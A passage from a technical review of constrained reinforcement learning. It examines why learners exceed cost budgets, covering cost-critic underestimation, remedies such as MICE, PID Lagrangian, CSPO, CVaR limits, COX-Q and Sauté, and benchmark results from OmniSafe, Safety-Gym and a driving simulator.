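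A gap that looks small on such a plot can be large relative to the budget. A total cost of 25, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, is 2.5 on the critic's discounted scale, so underestimating it by 1 would omit 40% of the cost.

Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an artificial cost in states that resemble earlier dangerous ones:

1. Store the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, in a compressed form.
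2. For each new state, find the ten most similar stored states. A stored state at distance $l$ counts as $0.001/(l^2+0.001)$, which is 1 for an identical state and falls quickly with distance.
3. Add up the ten numbers and take the square root. This is the intrinsic cost.
4. Multiply the intrinsic cost by a weight $\beta$ and add it to the environment's own cost when training the critic and estimating cost advantages.
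5. Compare the critic's estimate with costs measured along recent episodes, and raise $\beta$ if the estimate was too low or lower it if the estimate was too high.

Before MICE rescales the values, ten stored states at distance 0.1 give an intrinsic cost of 0.95, and ten at distance 1 give 0.1. The formula for $\beta$ also includes the factor $\gamma^n$ at the $n$-th update, which makes the artificial cost fade so that the critic can converge to the true values. At $\gamma=0.99$, this factor shrinks a correction at the 500th update to less than 1% of its original size.

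The tests covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. Each run lasted ten million steps with a budget of 25, and each method had six seeds. MICE had fewer violations than the four methods in the main comparison, and its returns were similar or better. On the running tasks, it stayed within budget throughout training. Its cost estimates were much closer to the measured costs than those of the ordinary learners.

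### Less bias or more caution?

Raising a learner's cost estimates makes it more cautious whether or not the estimates were too low. Fewer budget violations afterwards therefore don't prove that underestimation caused the earlier ones.

Gao and colleagues prove a bound on MICE's cost after one update. It is CPO's bound with the budget $d$ replaced by $d-I$, where $I$ is the new policy's expected discounted intrinsic cost. If the weighted intrinsic cost averages 0.05 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, then $I=0.05/(1-0.99)=5$, and the learner must satisfy CPO's constraint with a budget of 20 instead of 25. This smaller budget would tend to lower the true cost even if the critic were exact.

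Gao and colleagues tried to rule out mere caution by replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered the return, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. They conclude that MICE works because it raises the estimates in the right places. The result does show that a higher estimate need not mean fewer violations, but a constant is a poor test of caution:

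- Adding 5 to every predicted value lowers every TD error by 0.05 at $\gamma=0.99$, whatever the action. The constant cancels when the learner compares actions, so the actor has no reason to be more careful.
- Adding a constant to the cost of every step raises the predicted total by 300 for a constant of 3 and by 500 for a constant of 5. Either number is far above a budget of 25, so the learner would treat itself as over budget in both cases.

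Neither version makes the learner moderately more cautious, and the paper's description of the test fits both. With six seeds, the difference between 3 and 5 could also be partly due to chance.

A more informative comparison comes from Gao and colleagues, who gave PID Lagrangian two cost critics and used the higher estimate, just as TD3 uses the lower of two value estimates. On two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. MICE removed more of it, kept the cost closer to the budget and performed better. The less biased method was therefore safer, as would be expected if bias caused the overruns. But MICE also adds more cost, so greater caution could also explain the result.

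On the tasks where the robot has to reach a goal among hazards, MICE improved the return and still kept to the budget. This is harder to explain by caution alone, since a learner that only takes fewer risks should usually get a lower return. The intrinsic cost may have helped for reasons that have little to do with bias. The environment assigns a cost only when the robot is inside a hazard, whereas MICE starts adding one as the robot approaches. This earlier signal could help an actor find safe routes even if the critic's estimates were already correct on average.

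A cleaner experiment would lower the ordinary learner's budget until its true cost matched the corrected learner's, and then compare their returns. Equal returns would suggest that the correction had only made the learner more cautious. Another experiment could give the ordinary learner a far more accurate cost critic, fitted to a large amount of fresh data, as Ilyas and colleagues did with the reward critic in 2018. If the violations disappeared, critic error would be the likely cause. Neither study reports such a test. Gao and colleagues tried budgets of 0, 15 and 25 on one task, but only to show that MICE adapts to them.

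### Why does CPO exceed its budget?

Some evidence comes from people who were not promoting a particular remedy. In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a common benchmark of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. OpenAI released code for four standard algorithms. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *OmniSafe* that nobody had maintained this code since its release. They built a larger library of constrained algorithms and tested them on Safety-Gymnasium, a newer set of such tasks.

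OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists each algorithm's average cost after ten million steps, with a cost budget of 25. The tasks include six running tasks with a speed limit and eight navigation tasks, in which a simple robot or a car has to reach goals or press buttons. The table below shows on how many tasks each algorithm's average cost was over budget.

| Algorithm | Running tasks over budget | Navigation tasks over budget | Average cost on navigation tasks |
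|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 40.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 32.6 |
| PPO with PID controller | 0 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 30.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 28.7 |
| TRPO with PID controller | 0 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 24.0 |

CPO exceeded its budget on every navigation task, by between 4 and 24. If its average cost were equally likely to fall above or below the budget, and the tasks were independent, this would happen about once in 256 cases. Noisy evaluations are therefore unlikely to explain the excess.

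A constant underestimate can't cause this excess, because CPO, as published, starts each update from the measured cost. Gao and colleagues plotted a gap in the level of the estimates, which does not by itself explain CPO's violations. The gap could matter if the underestimates were larger in dangerous states than in safe ones, because the predicted cost of moving towards danger would then be too low. Gao and colleagues suspect this, but testing it would require measuring errors in the estimated cost differences between actions.

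CPO can also mispredict the change in cost when its critic is unbiased, because it treats cost as a linear function of the policy's parameters. The prediction is too low if cost rises faster and faster as the policy takes more risk. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the cost is $25x^2$, where $x$ describes how close a robot drives to obstacles. At $x=0.9$ the cost is 20.25, and the linear prediction allows $x$ to rise to 1.006, where the real cost is 25.3. This excess is small and shows up in the next measurement, so linearisation alone would not keep the cost at 40.

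A lasting excess requires an error that recurs at every update, and selection could cause such an error. Some policy changes appear to have a low cost only because the batch of episodes happened to contain few collisions of the relevant kind, and CPO's search favours these changes. The final check of the step uses the same batch, so it tends to repeat the error. An unbiased critic would not prevent this. The explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

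The results for TRPO with a PID controller fit the idea of a recurring error. The PID controller accumulates past violations, which CPO does not track, so a lasting excess keeps raising the controller's multiplier. On the task where a car drives to goals among hazards, the two algorithms earned almost the same reward (25.5), but the cost was 43.3 for CPO and 28.9 for TRPO with the PID controller. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so this comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it.

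### Off-policy learners that measure their cost

Off-policy critics should be more prone to error because they learn from old data. If wrong cost estimates were the main reason learners exceed their budgets, off-policy learners should do so much more often than on-policy ones.

OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* reports tests on ten tasks, again with a budget of 25. The numbers below are counts of the tasks on which the average final cost was over budget.

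| Base algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID controller |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| TD3 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SAC | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Eight of the ten tasks also appear in the on-policy tests. On those eight, the on-policy algorithms CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the budget on two. Among the off-policy algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian exceeded it on one, DDPG-Lagrangian on three and TD3-Lagrangian on four. The off-policy algorithms did only modestly worse as a group, and SAC-Lagrangian was the safest of the six.

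The difference may be so small because of how these learners set their multipliers. OmniSafe's code for TD3-Lagrangian, DDPG-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian updates the multiplier from the measured cost of episodes. The TD3 and DDPG versions use the cost critic only to train the actor. A constant underestimate by the cost critic therefore can't shift the budget in any of the three, though it can in the algorithm of Wu and colleagues.

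The result for SAC-Lagrangian looks very different from the poor constraint satisfaction that Wu and colleagues reported. If OmniSafe's version also uses measured costs, this could explain much of the difference. The experiments also differ because Wu and colleagues included button tasks, which are missing from OmniSafe's off-policy tests, and looked at costs throughout training. OmniSafe's table gives only the final averages, and a learner can exceed its budget for most of a run and still end below it.

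TD3-Lagrangian still went well over budget on some tasks. On the four-legged robot, its average cost was 63, compared with 913 for TD3 without a constraint. Errors in the estimated cost differences may have contributed. The actor's objective uses the lower of two reward estimates to guard against overestimated rewards, but it uses only one cost estimate and so has no similar protection against underestimated costs. In principle, the measured multiplier should rise to compensate for many such errors. But most of the running tasks had only a million training steps, which may not have been enough for the multiplier to settle.

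OmniSafe's developers trained off-policy learners for three million steps on the navigation tasks because they judged that the critics needed more data to become accurate in such random environments. That judgement is not a measurement of critic error.

### How much do other causes contribute?

The clearest evidence that multiplier lag and oscillation cause learners to exceed their budgets comes from the ablation of CAL, where costs swung severely without the augmented Lagrangian. The OmniSafe results suggest that lag does not explain most of the violations that remain at the end of training. PID controllers, which are meant to correct lag, lowered the average navigation cost of both PPO and TRPO by 2 to 5. They did not help off-policy learners overall, with 11 of 30 results over budget with the controller and 8 of 30 without it, though poor tuning of the controllers could hide a benefit.

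Sampling noise can make average costs very uncertain. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on one of the car's button tasks was 55.5, with a standard deviation of 89.6. Even an average of ten independent results with this spread would have a standard error of 28, barely less than the excess over the budget of 25. The same noise affects the multiplier during training. An off-policy epoch in OmniSafe's tests, for example, has only two episodes of 1,000 steps each.

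Exploration can make the cost during training higher than in tests. A learner has to try some risky actions to find out what they cost, and random variation in its actions can cause collisions that the same policy would otherwise avoid. Wu and colleagues reported training and test costs separately, and CAL did well on both. The methods that CAL beat also did worse in the tests, so exploration doesn't explain all of their violations.

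Early in training, a critic can underestimate the cost even if the actor isn't favouring actions whose cost the critic underestimates. A new critic typically predicts values near zero, while an untrained policy may already collide often, so the estimate stays too low until the critic has seen enough collisions. This is a particular problem when costs are rare. On one of the button tasks, even CAL's deliberately high estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of cost signals. An early underestimate can still lead to violations, but more data should remove it, whereas an underestimate caused by the actor's choice of actions would persist.

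A learner may exceed its budget because it has trouble finding a safe policy. On one of the car's button tasks, TRPO without a constraint earned a reward of 22 at a cost of 343. TRPO-Lagrangian's reward was slightly negative, and its cost was still 37.5. A learner that exceeded its budget because it underestimated the danger would be expected to take risks that raised its reward. TRPO-Lagrangian gave up all the reward and still collided too often, which suggests that it had not learned how to avoid collisions. The budget was achievable, since another algorithm in OmniSafe's tests reached a cost of 6.2, though also with a negative reward. A critic that can't tell which actions are dangerous might cause such a failure, but an underestimate of the overall cost would not.

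On-policy data does not remove these problems. Wu and colleagues also trained five on-policy methods for five million steps, and none of them stayed within budget on every task. These methods train their critics on fresher data, so violations can occur without errors from old replay data.

### Evidence from an advertising platform

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots, and the only direct measurements of cost-critic error come from the two groups that proposed remedies for it. Those groups chose the tasks and competing methods, and CAL made more updates per environment step than its competitors in the main comparison. OmniSafe's tests are less exposed to this problem, but they did not compare the critics' estimates with measured costs.

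Wu and colleagues also ran one real-world test on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. A policy set the advertisers' bids, and its task was to maximise their total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. The platform collected 51.2 million bidding records per week for four weeks and allowed only one policy update per week. Mistakes in the critic could therefore affect a whole week of bids before new data corrected them.

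| | CAL | Four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, week 3 | 18.2% | 20.9% to 23.1% |
| Violation rate, week 4 | 17.3% | 19.5% to 23.1% |
| Payments, week 3 (normalised) | 209 | 0 to 59 |
| Payments, week 4 (normalised) | 226 | 26 to 96 |

CAL had both the lowest violation rate and the highest payments, so it did not reduce violations simply by bidding less. But it still missed about one target in six, and the constraint in this test was a ratio of payments to revenue instead of a total cost. The test shows that CAL can be useful outside a simulator, but Wu and colleagues did not measure the error in the critics' predictions, so it is unclear whether the other methods missed more targets because their critics were too optimistic.

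## What keeps a learner within budget when its cost critic is wrong?

A cost critic can be wrong about the overall level of cost, the differences in cost between actions, or situations it has little data on. No remedy corrects all of these errors, and most remedies sacrifice some reward.

### Feedback from measured cost

If a learner sets its multiplier from the measured cost of whole episodes, a constant error in the critic can't shift the budget. PID Lagrangian does this and also corrects the multiplier's delay. Stooke and colleagues compute the multiplier from a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

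$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,D_k\big)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the measured cost minus the budget, and $I_k$ is the running total of these differences, which never falls below zero. $D_k$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ weight the three terms, and setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

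The table shows an invented run with a budget of 25, $K_I=0.1$ and $K_P=K_D=0.2$. The running total starts at 55, and the cost before the first row was 10.

| Measured cost | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 5.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | 8.5 |
| 35 | 6.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 6.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

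In the first row, the cost is under budget but rising quickly, so the derivative term raises the multiplier early. When the cost returns to the budget of 25, the proportional and derivative terms drop to zero immediately, while the integral term still reflects the earlier violations. The learner needs the integral term despite this lag, because it is the only one that isn't zero when the cost holds steady at the budget.

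Raising $K_I$ alone also reduces oscillation, but in tests with a simulated four-legged robot, a high $K_I$ made the multiplier jump between extremes and lowered the return. Adding a proportional term damped most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of settings. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the budget.

Other groups found the controller less helpful. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning. Belouadah and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with and without the controller on a task where a simple robot must reach goals, with a cost budget of 25. With the controller, the average return was 6.4 at a cost of 25.1. Without it, the return was 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. Poor tuning could explain this result, but the controller does need more tuning because it has three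 constants.

### Faster recovery from a violation

CSPO, which Belouadah and colleagues published in June 2026, also measures violations from episodes but adjusts its reaction to how steeply the cost responds to changes in the policy. Write $g$ for the excess over the budget and $\nabla g$ for the slope of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters. To first order, the shortest parameter change that removes the excess has length $g/\|\nabla g\|$. CSPO aims to remove a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess, which amounts to a temporary increase in the multiplier:

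$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\qquad\text{while } g>0$$

With an excess of 5 and $\alpha=0.3$, the extra term adds 0.015 to the multiplier where the cost's slope is 10 and 1.5 where it is 1. A large addition helps where the cost barely responds, but it could cause overshooting where the cost is steep. The term vanishes once the policy is within budget, so it doesn't change the best policy.

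Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated tasks, with five seeds each and a budget of 25. They counted how many epochs of 20,000 steps each learner needed to return to budget after a violation. The table shows results for four of the tasks. APPO is a version of PPO with an augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic penalty doesn't account for the slope.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID controller |
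|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot reaching goals | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Car pressing buttons | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Ant, speed limit | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 | 9.3 |

CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks and APPO on the other three. APPO's results suggest that much of the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian comes from reacting immediately to the current violation, with or without the slope. CSPO's average final cost was within budget on every task. But faster recovery didn't always mean fewer violations. When the simple robot had to press buttons, CSPO had 104 violations on average and PPO-Lagrangian had 83.

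CSPO estimates the slope from the cost critic's advantages, so errors in cost differences still affect the correction. If the critic halves every difference, the estimated slope is half its true size and the correction is twice as long as intended. An update meant to remove 30% of the excess would then remove about 60%. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that CSPO relies on accurate cost gradients, and that estimates of these gradients can be noisy when costs are rare.

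### Rejecting actions before they cause harm

Measured feedback comes too late if one failure is catastrophic, such as a walking robot falling and breaking. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) uses a critic to reject dangerous actions before the robot takes them. The cost is 1 for a failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the probability that an episode ends in failure.

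The critic is trained with the penalty from conservative Q-learning, with its sign reversed, so the penalty raises the estimated danger of actions that the policy chooses more often than they occur in the replay buffer. This is a sensible correction for a policy that has moved away from its data. If the data already match the policy, however, the penalty has no effect, and the critic can still underestimate familiar dangers.

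The agent is meant to draw actions from its policy until the critic's estimate for one of them is below a threshold, but in practice it draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate. Taking the lowest estimate favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates. If the actions were equally dangerous and the critic's errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 100 estimates would be 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. The overestimate deliberately built into the critic has to outweigh this effect.

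Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the failure probability after each update. It is similar to the CPO bound but subtracts $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantages. The CPO bound includes a term for the change in which states the policy visits. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a KL limit of 0.01, $\Delta$ would have to be 14 times the new policy's largest expected cost advantage to cancel that term, and overestimating by that much would make the agent very cautious.

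Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method in five simulated domains and report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than with earlier methods. They point out that some failures are unavoidable in this setting, because the critic needs examples of failures to learn what causes them.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

A budget of 25 on expected cost allows a policy whose cost is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth, because its average cost is 10.

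Worst-case SAC, which Qisong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead. The CVaR is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. For the policy in the example it is 100, so the policy exceeds the same budget. A later version trains critics that predict quantiles of the cost. The learner averages the highest quantiles to estimate the CVaR, then uses this estimate in place of the expected cost when it updates the actor and the multiplier.

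The stricter limit can greatly reduce reward. If a policy's cost is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the worst 10% of episodes average 17.5 above the mean. Keeping that average below 25 requires a mean cost below about 7.5, even if the critic is perfect.

CVaR accounts for bad luck in the environment but not for gaps in the critic's data. If the data contain none of the episodes that cost 100, every predicted quantile is 0 and so is the CVaR. Later methods therefore combine CVaR with the disagreement between several critics.

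### Upper bounds for fixed datasets

A learner with only a fixed dataset can't measure its policy's cost, so it has to compare an estimate with the budget. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper bound of the same form as CAL's, which is the average of several cost critics plus a multiple of their standard deviation.

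Their algorithm, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model to imitate the policy that collected the data. It then trains a simpler, faster policy with a penalty for moving away from this model. The upper bound determines the direction of each update:

- **Well below the budget:** the update only increases the estimated reward.
- **Well above the budget:** the update only reduces the estimated cost.
- **Near the budget:** the update combines both gradients. If they conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other.

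The table compares DRCORL with plain imitation and with CPQ, an earlier method that assigns high costs to actions outside the data. Each entry gives the return, scaled so that the dataset's lowest and highest returns are 0 and 1, followed by the cost in brackets. A cost above 1 is over budget.

| Robot | Imitation | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (4.36) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.89) |
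| HalfCheetah | 0.98 (19.04) | 0.71 (14.70) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.76 (12.14) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker2d | 0.78 (5.38) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.74 (0.30) |

Of the seven methods that Guo and colleagues compared, only DRCORL stayed within budget on all four robots. CPQ shows that a pessimistic method can be too cautious or not cautious enough. On Ant it stayed within budget but earned less reward than the worst episode in the dataset, and on HalfCheetah it went far over budget. DRCORL combines imitation, pessimistic critics and its update rule, so its results don't show how much the upper bound contributed.

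Guo and colleagues also prove that a policy close to the one that collected the data can't have a much higher cost. They interpret this as a guarantee that the new policy is as safe as the original, but the bound includes an extra term. With $\gamma=0.99$, costs of at most 1 per step and a KL divergence of 0.01, this term alone exceeds the highest possible cost, as in the CPO bound. Matching the original policy may not be enough to stay within budget, since imitation exceeded the budget by a factor of 4 to 19.

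### Why critics can agree and still be wrong

An upper bound based on disagreement assumes that critics disagree where they are likely to be wrong. But critics that learn from the same data can share an error that their disagreement doesn't reveal.

Suppose a robot collides once in every 1,000 passes through a narrow gap, and the dataset contains 500 passes. There is a 61% chance that none of them is a collision. Every critic that fits such a dataset well predicts a cost of zero at the gap, whatever its initial weights, so the standard deviation across the critics and the upper bound are also zero. Training each critic on a different random sample of the data wouldn't help, because none of the samples would contain a collision. Yet 500 passes without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below 0.6%.

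An error shared by all the critics can also be larger than their disagreement. If they all underestimate a cost by about 8 and the standard deviation of their estimates is 1, adding two standard deviations still leaves the bound about 6 too low. A larger multiple would cover this error, but it would also add a large margin wherever the critics disagree for harmless reasons.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) name this as the main limitation of their method in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. Their critics all learn from one pooled set of predictions, which may suppress disagreement about unfamiliar actions. They suggest making the critics more diverse, for example by adding a different fixed random function to each. This can preserve disagreement in places the agent has never visited, but it wouldn't reveal the collisions missing from the 500 passes.

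### What an upper bound rules out

An upper bound that is never too low can still reduce the return. A policy counts as safe only if its true cost plus the margin is within the budget, so any margin above zero can rule out some safe policies. For the delivery robot, a constant overestimate of 8 lowered the return from 1,875 to 1,411.

The margin usually varies between policies, which can do more harm. In this example the budget is 25, the average estimates are exact, and the bound adds two standard deviations:

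| Route | Return | True cost | Standard deviation of critics | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 22 | 1 | 24 |
| New | 15 | 18 | 5 | 28 |

The new route is safer and more rewarding, but the learner rejects it because the critics disagree about its cost. A learner that can collect new data might try the route and reduce the disagreement, if its exploration allows this. A learner with a fixed dataset can't try the route, so it never discovers that the route is better. If the bound exceeds the budget for every route, no policy is acceptable and the learner can only keep lowering the estimated cost.

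Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their bound narrows the set of allowed policies. Li, Kooij and Spaan had a similar problem with CAL on tasks where each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. CAL's original 20 network updates per environment step quickly made the policy too cautious, so they used one update per step.

### Exploring uncertain actions within the budget

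An off-policy learner can collect data with a different policy from the one it will eventually use. ORAC, which James McCarthy and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines worst-case SAC with CAL's augmented Lagrangian. It explores optimistically, favouring actions that might bring high reward at low cost, given the critics' uncertainty. This addresses the problem of the rejected route, but ORAC doesn't enforce the safety budget while it collects data, and the actions it favours may turn out to have very high costs.

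COX-Q, the algorithm of Li, Kooij and Spaan, adds the missing limit. Exploration starts from the current policy's average action and shifts it in three stages:

1. **Choose a direction.** If the estimated cost is within budget, the shift follows the slope of an optimistic reward estimate. If it is over budget, the direction also takes the cost into account.
2. **Resolve conflicts.** When the policy is over budget, the combined direction may still raise the cost or lower the reward. COX-Q then replaces it with the closest direction that does neither.
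3. **Limit the step.** COX-Q takes the longest step that keeps the average cost estimate within budget. If the estimate is already over budget and the step would raise it further, the step length is zero.

Suppose an action has two components, speed and steering, with equal and independent random variation. The reward's slope is (4, 1), the cost's slope is (1, −1) and the multiplier is 1. The combined direction is (4, 1) − (1, −1) = (3, 2), which would raise the cost by 1 per unit of step size. Removing the part that points along the cost's slope gives (2.5, 2.5), which leaves the cost unchanged to first order and still raises the reward.

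For the third stage, suppose the budget on the critic's scale is 2.5, the critic estimates a cost of 2.3, and the cost rises by 0.4 per unit of distance. The longest allowed step is then 0.5. But if the true cost is 3.3, the policy is already over budget and the step should be zero. Li, Kooij and Spaan warn that the cost of data collection "is not effectively controlled" while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training. As partial protection, COX-Q measures the cost of recent steps and shortens the maximum step if that cost is too high.

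COX-Q also applies truncated quantile critics to cost, discarding the lowest quantiles instead of the highest to counter underestimation. If the pooled cost quantiles are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, their average is 4, and discarding the lowest raises it to 5. This overestimates the cost even if all five quantiles are correct, because some episodes have zero cost.

COX-Q discards the lowest cost quantiles only on the running tasks. Li, Kooij and Spaan found that discarding too many quantiles can hinder learning on the navigation tasks, where costs and rewards are rare. On those tasks, they keep all quantiles and update the actor and the multiplier with an upper bound on the CVaR, as in worst-case SAC.

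### COX-Q in data collection and in tests

The first experiments ran each method with ten seeds on four running robots with a speed limit. During data collection, COX-Q's cost stayed near or below the budget, most reliably in the middle and later parts of training. In tests, its cost soon fell almost to zero while its returns were high. The competing methods had higher costs during data collection on at least one robot. The humanoid is a weak test of safety, because no competing method made it run fast enough to break the limit. The paper gives the budget as 5 in one place and 25 in another, so it is unclear how much of the budget COX-Q left unused.

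On five navigation tasks with a budget of 10, COX-Q's critics underestimated the cost early in training, and the policy exceeded its budget in both data collection and tests. The bias later shrank to about zero, and costs in both settled below the budget. COX-Q's returns matched or beat those of the other off-policy methods, with the clearest advantage on the harder tasks.

The special exploration rule made little difference on these tasks. Versions without it or with ORAC's exploration performed about as well as the full method. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps. Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that underestimated costs, more than how the agent explores, are the main obstacle when costs are rare.

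The last experiment used a driving simulator with three scenarios: overtaking on a highway, an intersection and a T-junction. After training, each method was tested on 2,000 episodes per scenario. The table shows totals across the three scenarios. Unsafe events during data collection are collisions and driving off the road, and the test figures also include driving on the wrong side of the road. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

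| Method | Unsafe events in data collection | Unsafe test episodes out of 6,000 | Timeouts in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID controller | 14,179 | 933 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 330 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q was the safest in tests, but CAL had fewer unsafe events during data collection in all three scenarios. COX-Q had less than half as many unsafe events as ORAC during data collection and was about equally safe in tests. The main difference in tests was that ORAC often failed to finish, including in 44% of the overtaking episodes, where a car can avoid collisions by staying behind the slow vehicle.

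These figures come from one training run per method, so small differences may be due to chance. Li, Kooij and Spaan also had to write their own version of ORAC, because its code wasn't available, and they changed its critics for this experiment. None of the methods met the budget, an average cost of 0.01 per episode. They set the budget close to zero so that the learner would act as if over budget throughout training. With each unsafe event adding a cost of 10, COX-Q averaged at least 0.23.

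### Safe on average or in every episode

A limit on expected cost constrains the worst episodes only weakly. *Saute RL* reports the costs of several learners that trained a simulated car to reach goals among hazards. The table gives the average cost per episode and the levels that 90% and 99% of episodes did not exceed.

| Method | Average | 90% of episodes | 99% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
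| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Learner with a CVaR limit | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID Lagrangian had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, but its worst-case cost was higher. The learner with a CVaR limit had no cost in most episodes, but a cost of 39 or more in some. Such high costs can occur even when the learner satisfies its limit exactly, because CVaR is an average over the worst episodes. If one episode in 100 has a cost of 200 and the rest have none, the worst 10% average only 20.

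*Saute RL* proposes Sauté, a method that adds the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can act more carefully as an episode uses it up. All four methods had similar task scores, so the lower costs didn't come from abandoning the task. Sauté's average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes incurred no cost, so the rest must have averaged about 22 or more.

A learned critic alone can't guarantee that every episode is safe. That takes something like a backup controller known to be safe or a reliable test of whether a state is dangerous. Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't assume either is available, so they can limit the probability of failure but can't rule failures out. A limit of 1% per episode would still allow an average of ten catastrophic failures in 1,000 training episodes.
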